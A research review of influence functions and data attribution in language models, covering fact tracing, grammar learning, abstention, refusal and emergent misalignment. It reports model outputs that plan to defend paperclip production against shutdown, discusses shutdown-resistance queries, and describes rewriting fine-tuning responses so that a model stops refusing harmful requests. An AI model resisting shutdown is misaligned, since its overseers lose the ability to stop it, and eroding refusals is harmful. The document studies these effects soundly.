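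When passages were ranked using only a third of the layers at a time, the middle layers generally gave the most thematic matches. For a role-play query about superintelligence, the middle layers gave high scores to an article arguing that a machine with a fixed goal would disable its own off switch. The upper layers gave high scores to a text about businesses that "survive and thrive", and the lower layers to a text that contained the word "superintelligent" but was about fake videos.

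Damping may partly explain why average influence is spread evenly across layers. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average curvature, which makes layers with very different curvature more comparable. A single constant for the whole network would have reduced the contribution of layers with low curvature. The method also leaves out the attention layers and ignores interactions between layers, which Hong and colleagues found to matter in deep networks. The differences between queries are harder to attribute to damping, since every query used the same settings.

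In another role-play query, the assistant had to plan the production of a large number of paperclips while thinking like a superintelligent agent. The assistant proposed building automated factories, defending them against attempts to stop production, and continuing until resources ran out. According to the talk, the 20 most influential passages for the largest model were mostly online articles about the risks of AI, and many of them discussed a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips at any cost. Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-play comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

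The best evidence for imitation is that asking about staplers instead of paperclips did not produce this sort of reply, so the word "paperclips" itself seems to bring up a familiar story. The passages alone could not rule out planning, because a model that really planned might also have learned to do so from texts about machines pursuing goals.

### When the order of words matters

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", all of the most influential passages mentioned the first president before naming Washington. That order might only reflect how people usually write. To find out, Grosse and colleagues wrote new sentences and calculated the influence they would have had as training text. They used an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the probability of the name given the rest of the sentence.

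Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the office came before the name. Removing the name reduced the influence almost to zero. When the name came before the office, the sentence kept some influence, but deleting everything except the name did not change that influence, so the stated relation between name and office added nothing.

This is stronger evidence than a list of top passages. The researchers chose every sentence themselves, so pre-selection can't explain the result, and because the names were invented, the training text can't have contained them more often in one order. Leaving out the attention layers could have contributed to the asymmetry, because those layers move information between tokens. However, the training objective gives a good reason to expect it. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that begins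 with the name teaches it to predict the office from the name, not the name from the office.

Other researchers later fine-tuned GPT-3 on synthetic statements in one order and tested it on the reverse order. *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* reports that the model did no better than chance, a failure now known as the reversal curse.

### Facts and procedures

If a model recalls the answer to a mathematics problem, a few training passages containing that answer should have most of the influence. If it applies a method, many passages should each help a little, and the same passages should help with similar problems. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in two versions of Cohere's language model Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

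Each model received 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers used only types of reasoning problem that the model got right at least 80% of the time, and computed influence scores for the whole written solution. They sampled 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, from throughout pretraining and applied EK-FAC to the multilayer perceptron layers.

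They divided each score by the size of the passage's gradient, which tends to reduce noise, and then looked for answers in the top 500 passages for each question (the top 0.01% of the sample).

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Factual answers found, counting repeats | 30 | 15 |
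| Reasoning answers found, counting repeats | 2 | 0 |

(Two answers among 40 questions would be 5%, so the paper's figure of 7.4% does not quite match its count.)

The contrast between factual and reasoning questions depends on how many answers to each the sample contained. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample for reasoning answers outside the top 500 passages. They found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one, and they found only three steps across all the slope and equation questions. Relevant arithmetic passages therefore existed but did not rank highly, while the sample may have contained almost no answers or steps for the slope and equation questions. The height of Mount Everest probably appears in far more passages than any particular sum does, so a factual answer has more chances to reach the top 500.

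The evidence for methods doesn't have this problem. Passages showing how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's. Across all 5 million passages, influence scores for different questions of the same type were positively correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

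The p-values for these correlations are all below 0.00000004, but across 5 million passages, a correlation of only 0.0025 would be enough to produce p-values this low. A control experiment is more informative than the p-values. Ruis and colleagues wrote questions that resembled the reasoning problems but needed no reasoning, and the influence scores for these questions mostly did not correlate. Shared wording can't fully explain the correlations, then, though the researchers think the formatting of the solutions accounts for some of the effect.

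They also found that individual passages usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and that total influence varied less between reasoning questions. They had divided each score by the information in the completion (its negative log-probability), which could create part of the difference. If a passage's effects on the tokens of a completion are unrelated, their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, while the information grows in proportion to that number. A completion with four times as much information would then have about half the adjusted influence. The finding is therefore secure only if reasoning and factual completions contain similar amounts of information.

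For reasoning questions, material from the question-and-answer site StackExchange was ten times as common among the top passages as in the training data, and other code was about twice as common. Similar patterns appeared among the bottom-ranked passages, which made the solutions less likely. Code evidently has a large effect on reasoning in both directions, so these figures alone don't show that training on more code would help.

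Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may solve problems by recalling passages so rare that the sample missed them, which would reverse their main conclusion. They consider this unlikely for simple sums, citing the relevant methods at the top of the rankings and the correlations. Their case is strongest for slopes, where both kinds of evidence agree. Even there, the scores leave out the fine-tuning data and the attention layers, which may carry out part of the reasoning.

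### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* searched all 365 million passages in the training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, so sampling can't explain its results. The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located, each written as a sentence ending with the correct answer. The paper compared the influence method TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search method, and with Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning.

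The first test used another language model to decide whether each of the top ten passages for a fact stated that fact. The second test measured each passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one extra step and recording the change in the probability of the answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
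| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient similarity | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient similarity, scaled to length 1 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about 2.5 times as much effect on the answer. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. The passages that best support a claim are therefore often not the ones that would most increase the probability the model assigns to it.

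The measure of effect somewhat favours gradient methods, because a single training step moves the parameters along a gradient and gradient scores are designed to predict the result of such a step. Even so, unscaled gradient similarity did worse than keyword search. The choice of normalization therefore mattered more than TrackStar's main curvature correction, which only raised the effect from 1.95% to 2.11%. The test also measures what the finished model would learn from a passage now, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during pretraining.

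Many of the other passages TrackStar retrieved could support a reasonable guess at the answer. When the query named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. For a question about a person's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which suggests Dutch. Overall, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer. Some were plainly noise, such as a podcast about games and comics retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

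The most common facts had fewer supporting passages in the top ten than moderately common facts did, possibly because the model learned them early and their gradients had become small by the final checkpoint. Some of these queries were also badly formed, such as one asking which country "City" is in.

The researchers also searched for passages that influenced the model's wrong answers to 1,592 queries. For 28.5% of these queries, at least one top passage supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset listed him as a comedian. Far more passages matched only part of the query or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

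TrackStar found more supporting passages as models grew and trained for longer. Grosse and colleagues found a trend towards abstraction, but in both cases the influential passages of larger models were closer in meaning to the query. For a simple fact, the closest passage in meaning may be one that states it, so the two findings need not conflict. TrackStar compresses every gradient to the same number of dimensions, whatever the model's size. Adding dimensions had almost stopped improving the results for the smaller models but was still improving them for the largest, so the true trend may be stronger than the measured one.

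### Results from 2026

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports the opposite result for keyword search. It compared how well different methods find the training examples that express a given fact, using Pythia-1B and 66 queries. In the top 50 results, keyword search (BM25) found 34.9% of those examples and gradient similarity found 49.3%.

The number of candidates may explain much of the disagreement. Kachler and colleagues' methods searched 5,473 examples, whereas TrackStar searched hundreds of millions. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports that TRAK, an older gradient method, scored 0.401 when each query had 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, so it would be 1 if a correct passage always came first. A gradient method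 that works on a small fine-tuning set may therefore fail on a pretraining corpus.

Kachler and colleagues searched for 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random ordering would give about 0.007. LESS, a method that compares scaled gradients, scored 0.659, and keyword search scored 0.292. DataInf, which accounts for curvature by approximating the inverse Hessian, scored 0.152, so in this test one attempt to include curvature did worse than methods that ignored it. Because the toxic examples were known in advance, the test measures how well a method finds a certain kind of text, not what the model learned from it.

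One method trains a small text encoder to imitate the gradient-based rankings of a larger model, Qwen3-4B. Once trained, the encoder scores examples 35 times faster than the best gradient method compared on that model. Its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text it has not seen, so it is less suitable for finding unexpected influences in a large and varied corpus.

Researchers can now run gradient methods on models twice the size of the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their software on Qwen models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs. They were measuring speed, and each run scored only 512 training passages. A search of 10 million passages would require about 20,000 times as many training gradients.

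## Testing whether influential examples carry the learned property

The researchers who searched large training corpora judged the top-ranked passages by reading them. They didn't know which passages the model had learned a behaviour from, so they had nothing to check a ranking against. A *filtered corpus* provides such a check. If deleting every example of some property from the training data makes a behaviour disappear, the model needed those examples, and an accurate influence ranking should place many of them near the top.

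Linguists had already used filtered corpora to find out what language models can learn without direct examples. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" and found that models still generalized to them, because related phrases remained in the data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) review that work in *Under the Influence* and apply the same design to influence functions, which they believe nobody had done before.

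### The filtered-corpus design

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun, and split the training corpus into sentences with it and sentences without it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on only the sentences without the property.
3. Keep the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. For each of those items, rank the training sentences by their influence on the full model, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

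The design depends on a filter that can recognize the property, and it assumes that particular examples carry that property. If a model can infer a rule from many other sentences, filtering won't remove the behaviour.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They tested four grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not:

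- Existential "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?".
- Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which need a negative or similar context: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".

A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time.

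They also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To count as knowing a fact, the model had to rank the correct answer above all the alternatives in three different wordings. Because their main corpus covered few of these facts, they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the full model knew, they removed every sentence that named both entities, as well as sentences that named just one, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more.

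### Whether the models needed the removed sentences

The table gives the results for the largest grammar model and for the two models tested on facts. The last two columns count the items that only one of the two models got right.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
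| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, main corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Filtering reduced accuracy on reflexives and negative polarity items to about the level of guessing. But the filtered model still got 91.3% of the existential "there" pairs right, so the influence test for that phenomenon used only 69 of 1,000 pairs. One likely reason for the high accuracy is that the filter missed some sentences. In a sample of 100 sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues checked by hand, it caught 78% of the real cases.

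The last column gives a rough idea of how much of the difference could be due to chance. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed. The two models in each comparison started from the same parameters but saw their data in different orders, so some answers would probably have changed even without filtering. If chance changes as many answers in one direction as in the other, it could account for about 100 of the 354 reflexive pairs and about 160 of the 261 Wikipedia facts.

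Sindlinger and colleagues have another explanation for the facts. Removing sentences about Warsaw may keep Warsaw from competing with the right answer to questions about other capitals, so that the model can answer Prague for the Czech Republic. Repeating the training with several seeds would help separate the two explanations, but they didn't have the compute. Some facts in the test may therefore never have depended on the removed sentences, in which case we shouldn't expect any influence method to trace the facts to them.

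### Comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one

A training sentence can make "The boy hurt himself" more likely without teaching the model anything about reflexives. A sentence about a boy's injury might do so, but it would make "The boy hurt herself" more likely too. To cancel such effects, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by the *influence contrast*:

contrast(z) = score(z, correct sentence) − score(z, incorrect sentence)

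Suppose the training sentence about the injury scores 0.50 for the correct sentence and 0.48 for the incorrect one, while "He taught himself to read" scores 0.30 and 0.05. The injury sentence ranks first by score for the correct sentence alone, but the reflexive sentence ranks first by contrast, the difference between the two scores (0.25 versus 0.02).

The two rankings gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but ranking by the contrast turned up far more sentences with the property for reflexives and negative polarity items. The difference matters for earlier searches of pretraining text because they mostly ranked passages by their influence on a single completion. Grosse and colleagues, for example, did not subtract each passage's influence on a reply that accepted being shut down.

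### What the rankings found

Sindlinger and colleagues sampled 5 million training sentences, keeping each property as common as it was in the full corpus. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, scaling every gradient to length 1. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Method | Existential "there" | Wh-islands | Negative polarity items | Reflexives |
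|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 76.7 | 37.1 | 34.5 | 11.9 |
| TrackStar | 77.8 | 15.4 | 45.2 | 20.1 |
| K-FAC | 85.5 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four, which is some evidence that handling curvature better improves the ranking. But on wh-islands, TrackStar's partial correction did much worse than no correction.

Keyword search (BM25) scored 100% on reflexives, about as well as K-FAC on wh-islands, and worse than the best influence method on the rest. The perfect score partly reflects the test's design. The sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the reflexive, so the contrast cancels most other words and favours training sentences that contain a word like "himself". The filter also recognized reflexives by their spelling, so any such sentence counts as a success. Matching the differing word helps less in the pair about playing, because that word is "not",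 which appears in many sentences without a negative polarity item.

Most of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun, and a model needs that link to choose "himself" over "herself".

When a top sentence did have the property, it usually contained the same word as the query. In the largest model, 96% of the top sentences with a reflexive had the same one as the query, and only 3.5% had a different one. Negative polarity items varied more, and 17% of those sentences had a different item from the query's. The reflexive results give little sign that the model learned an abstract rule covering all reflexives. They don't contradict Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence becomes more abstract in larger models, because even the largest model tested here had only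 356 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the smallest model in that study.

There are two reasons for caution about the percentages. Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same search for test pairs that had not met the condition in step 3. For reflexives and wh-islands, the top ten contained the property almost as often as before. The scores therefore seem to reflect resemblance between sentences even where the model's answer didn't depend on them. The results also change with the rule for deciding which pairs a model gets right. Adjusting sentence probabilities for length raised K-FAC's result from 30% to 46% for reflexives and lowered it from 51% to 28% for negative polarity items, where only eight pairs were left.

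### Facts and single names

For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities when the model had trained on the main corpus, and at most 26% when it had trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. A sentence chosen at random from the 5 million would almost never name both entities, so the rankings are informative, but most of the top sentences could not have stated the fact.

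In K-FAC's results for Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling the gradients to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a large weight. Other top sentences contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different answer or no entity.

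Sentences that name only one of the two entities may be wrongly counted as failures here. Step 2 also removed many of them, so the filtered model's failure could be due to losing either the sentences that stated the fact or the ones that made a name familiar. Earlier work cited by Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing just the sentences that name both entities only partly suppresses a fact.

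This supports one of the main findings of *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, that the passages with the most influence on a fact often don't state it. The paper's comparison with keyword search is harder to confirm. Keyword search did worse than the influence methods on facts here, but largely because contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the word "France" to search for. It improved substantially when it used only the correct sentence.

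### Sentences that help without containing the property

Removing the top sentences that lack the property and retraining can show whether they matter to the model, which checking them against a filter can't. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran this removal test for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, with different starting parameters but the same data order.

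Their measured quantity, like the influence contrast, compares an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. If m is the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the other, the loss on the pair is

log(1 + exp(−m))

The gradient of this loss is −1/(1 + exp(m)) times the gradient of the margin m. A pair the model gets right by a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05 in magnitude, while a pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5. The ranking therefore favours training sentences that help where the model's preference is weak.

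For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues ranked the training sentences with EK-FAC and set aside *direct evidence*, the sentences their filter recognized as examples of the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting parameters. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies.

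Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on pairs not used for the ranking more than removing the random ones did, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 best keyword matches. The effect was specific, since removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon but only 0.3 points on another.

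For five phenomena, there was enough direct evidence to remove 60,000 examples, and this did less damage than removing the influential indirect evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the removed direct examples were chosen at random and many others stayed in the corpus. Still, the result shows that a sentence can matter a great deal without containing the property. The share of top sentences that contain the property, which Sindlinger and colleagues measured, therefore tests what kind of sentence ranks highly and may understate how well the ranking finds the sentences that matter.

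Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the top 60,000 sentences, and at most 34.1%. These figures are much lower than most of Sindlinger and colleagues' percentages, partly because the list has 60,000 entries rather than ten. For ten of the phenomena, the whole corpus contained fewer than 60,000 direct examples, too few to fill the list.

The indirect evidence resembled the phenomenon in structure more than in vocabulary. Its keyword similarity to the test pairs was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, it met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. One test pair had a long subject with a relative clause and required the model to choose "themselves" over "itself". An influential sentence for that phenomenon was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves",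 which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

Grosse and colleagues found that small models' top passages mostly shared words with the query, and even their smallest model was 12 times the size of these. The results may differ partly because they scored a single completion, which leaves in the influence of shared words. Subtracting the score of a nearly identical sentence removes most of that influence. Some of the word-matching they saw might therefore reflect how they posed the query as well as the size of the model.

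The retraining results are the best evidence in this group of studies that an influence ranking can find data a language model learned from. But they concern a large group of sentences, so they don't confirm any individual score. The unseen test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used for the ranking. The effects were largest for phenomena the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the models' accuracy was only 31% before any removal, well below chance, so a further drop is hard to interpret as a loss of grammatical knowledge. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

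### Reweighting and rewriting examples

Removing examples has worked less well when the model is already pretrained. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied *abstention*, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank the supervised fine-tuning examples, each an instruction with a response, by their influence on the probability of abstaining in 300 separate queries.

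Luo and colleagues then selected the top and bottom 2.5% of the ranked examples. If the scores predicted the effects of retraining, doubling the weight of the top examples or deleting the bottom ones would make the model abstain more often, and the opposite changes would make it abstain less. They fine-tuned again from the same base model with the data in the same order, and used random sets of examples as controls.

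Changing the weights had weak and unstable effects, some of them in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a consistent relationship between the strength of the change and its effect.

Next, Luo and colleagues kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. Rewriting the selected responses to abstain made the models abstain more often, and rewriting them to answer made the models abstain less often. Both effects were much larger and lasted longer than those of reweighting, and they were larger than those of rewriting random examples. The increase in abstention was concentrated on the kinds of question they had used for the ranking.

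They repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the results on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals, where a higher score is safer. The model scored 0.841 with the original data.

| Change to the selected examples | Top of ranking | Bottom of ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
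| Responses rewritten to do the opposite | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |

Doubling the weight of the top examples slightly lowered the score when it should have raised it, and doubling the weight of the bottom examples slightly raised it when it should have lowered it. Rewriting examples to discourage refusal lowered the score sharply even when the examples were random, and more when they were influential. The advantage of choosing examples by influence was not consistent across tests. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, this rewriting reduced the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for the top examples and 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting the top examples to refuse halved the model's score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests.

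Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when reweighting fails. But as they acknowledge, the success of rewriting doesn't confirm the scores, because the formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, not its content. Geertsema and Geertsema's work on house prices showed how much the effects of these two changes can differ.

Examples from both ends of the ranking were also more closely related to unanswerable questions than the fine-tuning data as a whole was. One prompt near the bottom asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them confidently. Rewriting such a response gives the model new training on the relevant subject, whether or not the original had taught it anything. The rankings may therefore be better at finding examples on that subject than at identifying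 which of them strengthened the behaviour.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported similar trouble with deletion in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried to remove the source of several habits that OLMo models acquire in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used many attribution methods, but filtering out the examples with a habit and retraining often had very little effect. The bold-text result is less certain than the others. One commenter on the post described a quick replication that, like the rewriting experiments, changed the examples instead of deleting them. Removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help, and the commenter also couldn't reproduce the large initial difference in bold text between the base and fine-tuned models.

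Several differences could explain why removal worked for Dai and colleagues but not here. Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the models never saw the removed sentences, whereas a pretrained model may already know how to abstain or use bold text before fine-tuning begins. Many of the remaining fine-tuning examples may teach the same habit. Dai and colleagues also compared two nearly identical sentences, while Luo and colleagues measured the probability of whole abstaining responses, and the examples could affect that probability through their wording. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

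These failures weaken any causal reading of the observational findings. They come from fine-tuning, so they don't show what removing the shutdown passages from a pretraining corpus would do. But they concern the kind of behaviour people most often want to explain, such as refusing a request. For that behaviour, the scores failed to predict the effect of changing the training data, which is what they are meant to estimate.

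### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad advice on one subject, makes it behave badly in general. It suits data attribution because researchers know which dataset caused the problem and can ask which examples in it contributed most.

Jaburi and colleagues studied this in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), which *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) lists as a withdrawn conference submission. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Jaburi's team found gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC, so correcting for curvature may add little in this setting. Sindlinger and colleagues also include the paper among those that don't clearly isolate the property being traced.

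*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that approximations to influence functions can find them and estimate their relative effect. The most harmful examples differ between models, so a list made for one model may be a poor guide to cleaning the data for another.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched pretraining text for the origins of emergent misalignment. It found internal features in four open models that changed misaligned behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Attribution traced these features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a language model had written from the same content did, even in other models.

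The documents were on the right subject, but training on them was not enough. The researchers suggest that the format of the responses or the style of model-written text is central. The experiment can't separate these explanations because format and style changed together. It also doesn't rule out that the documents helped form the features during pretraining, which only a change to the pretraining data could test. Similarly, nobody has shown that training on the passages about survival listed by Grosse and colleagues would make a model more likely to resist being shut down.

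### How far attribution methods agree

A finding made with one method would be easier to trust if other methods ranked the same examples highly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They then scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

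They measured agreement in three ways:

- *Representational alignment* is high when two methods represent the same documents as similar to each other.
- *Functional alignment* is the rank correlation between the two methods' scores.
- *Cross-method predictability* is how often one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other ranks higher, where guessing would give 50%.

Methods of different kinds agreed little on any measure. Gradient and embedding methods had a negligible correlation. Predictability was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Among mixed pairs, only those combining a shared-word method with an embedding method exceeded 65%. The pattern was stable across models.

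The results for the gradient methods look contradictory. Gradient similarity and a method that approximates the inverse Hessian had high representational alignment and predictability, but negligible functional alignment. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, but not on the full ranking.

However, a full ranking consists of such pairs. Kendall's τ, one of the rank correlations they report, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The predictability test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule can reverse the order. Suppose two methods agree on 80% of pairs for one query and on 20% for another. Predictability is 80% for both, because the rule for the second query reverses the order. Kendall's τ is 0.6 for the first query and −0.6 for the second, so it averages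 zero. High predictability with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the methods order documents in opposite ways for some queries. This disagreement is serious for anyone who wants to know whether an example encouraged or discouraged a behaviour.

Applying the same curvature approximation differently can also change the ranking of training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues compared versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC on 16 pairs of sentences per phenomenon. Adding EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction hardly changed the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But when they compressed the query gradients to score many queries in one pass, as Grosse and colleagues had done, the correlation with the other versions was only 0.20 to 0.75. The other versions compressed the training gradients instead, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking was less accurate.

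Despite this, the share of the compressed-query version's top ten sentences that had the property was within six percentage points of the best version's. Conclusions about which kinds of passage rank highest may therefore hold even if a change of method reorders the rest of the list. Ruis and colleagues' evidence that models reuse procedures comes partly from the top passages and partly from correlations across all 5 million, and the correlations are more vulnerable to a change of method.

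## What a ranking of training examples leaves unexplained

Suppose the influence scores for a query are numerically correct, and every method agrees on them. Explaining a behaviour from the ranking still takes four steps of inference:

1. The measured quantity captures the behaviour.
2. The highest-ranked examples affect that quantity.
3. The property those examples share is what the model learned from.
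4. Knowing this explains the behaviour.

Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold.

### What the loss on a reply measures

For a language model, influence is usually measured on the loss for a whole reply, which is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Most tokens in a harmful reply are harmless, and they count as much as the rest. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens, and only two express the harmful attitude. One training passage raises the log-probability of each of the other 48 tokens by 0.01, for a total of 0.48. A second passage raises the log-probability of each of the two harmful tokens by 0.2, for a total of 0.40. The first passage ranks higher, although it has no effect on the two tokens we want to explain.

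Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the reply with the strength of a concept inside the model. They take a direction v in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) that represents a trait such as "evil". The direction can come from a probe, a simple linear classifier fitted to the activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. If a(x, θ) are the activations on a query x, the new measured quantity is

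c(x, θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Giving a training example z more weight then changes the concept's strength at the rate

−∇c(x, θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The curvature and the training gradients are the same as in the ordinary formula and only the query's gradient differs, so computing the scores takes about as long.

A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by subject and added up each group's influence. The top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences when they measured influence on the loss, but historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality when they used the "evil" direction instead. Totals for the loss measure a change in a loss, while totals for the "evil" direction measure a change in an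 activation, so it means little that the top group's total was nearly 2,000 times as large with the "evil" direction.

In their main experiments, on emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets (extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic), each half benign and half misaligned. They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the resulting model for evil or sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the top examples lowered the trait substantially with every method, including ordinary influence functions, but the new measure generally gave a cleaner separation. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a model that was more "evil" than one trained on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the score rose from about 1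 to about 10.

Deletion therefore worked better here than it did for Luo and colleagues or for Rosser and Lee. This may be because half of each dataset was misaligned by design, so the trait had an obvious source in the fine-tuning data.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster methods from a simplified version of their formula, which replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and drops the terms that describe how parameters affect activations. This version compares v with the gradient of the training loss at that layer. *Projection difference* replaces this gradient with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response to the same prompt. *Vector filter* leaves out the model's own response and measures how strongly the training example activates the concept. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding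 the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in the arithmetic dataset, whose subject is far from the trait. But it did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning a base model on all of that data raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8.

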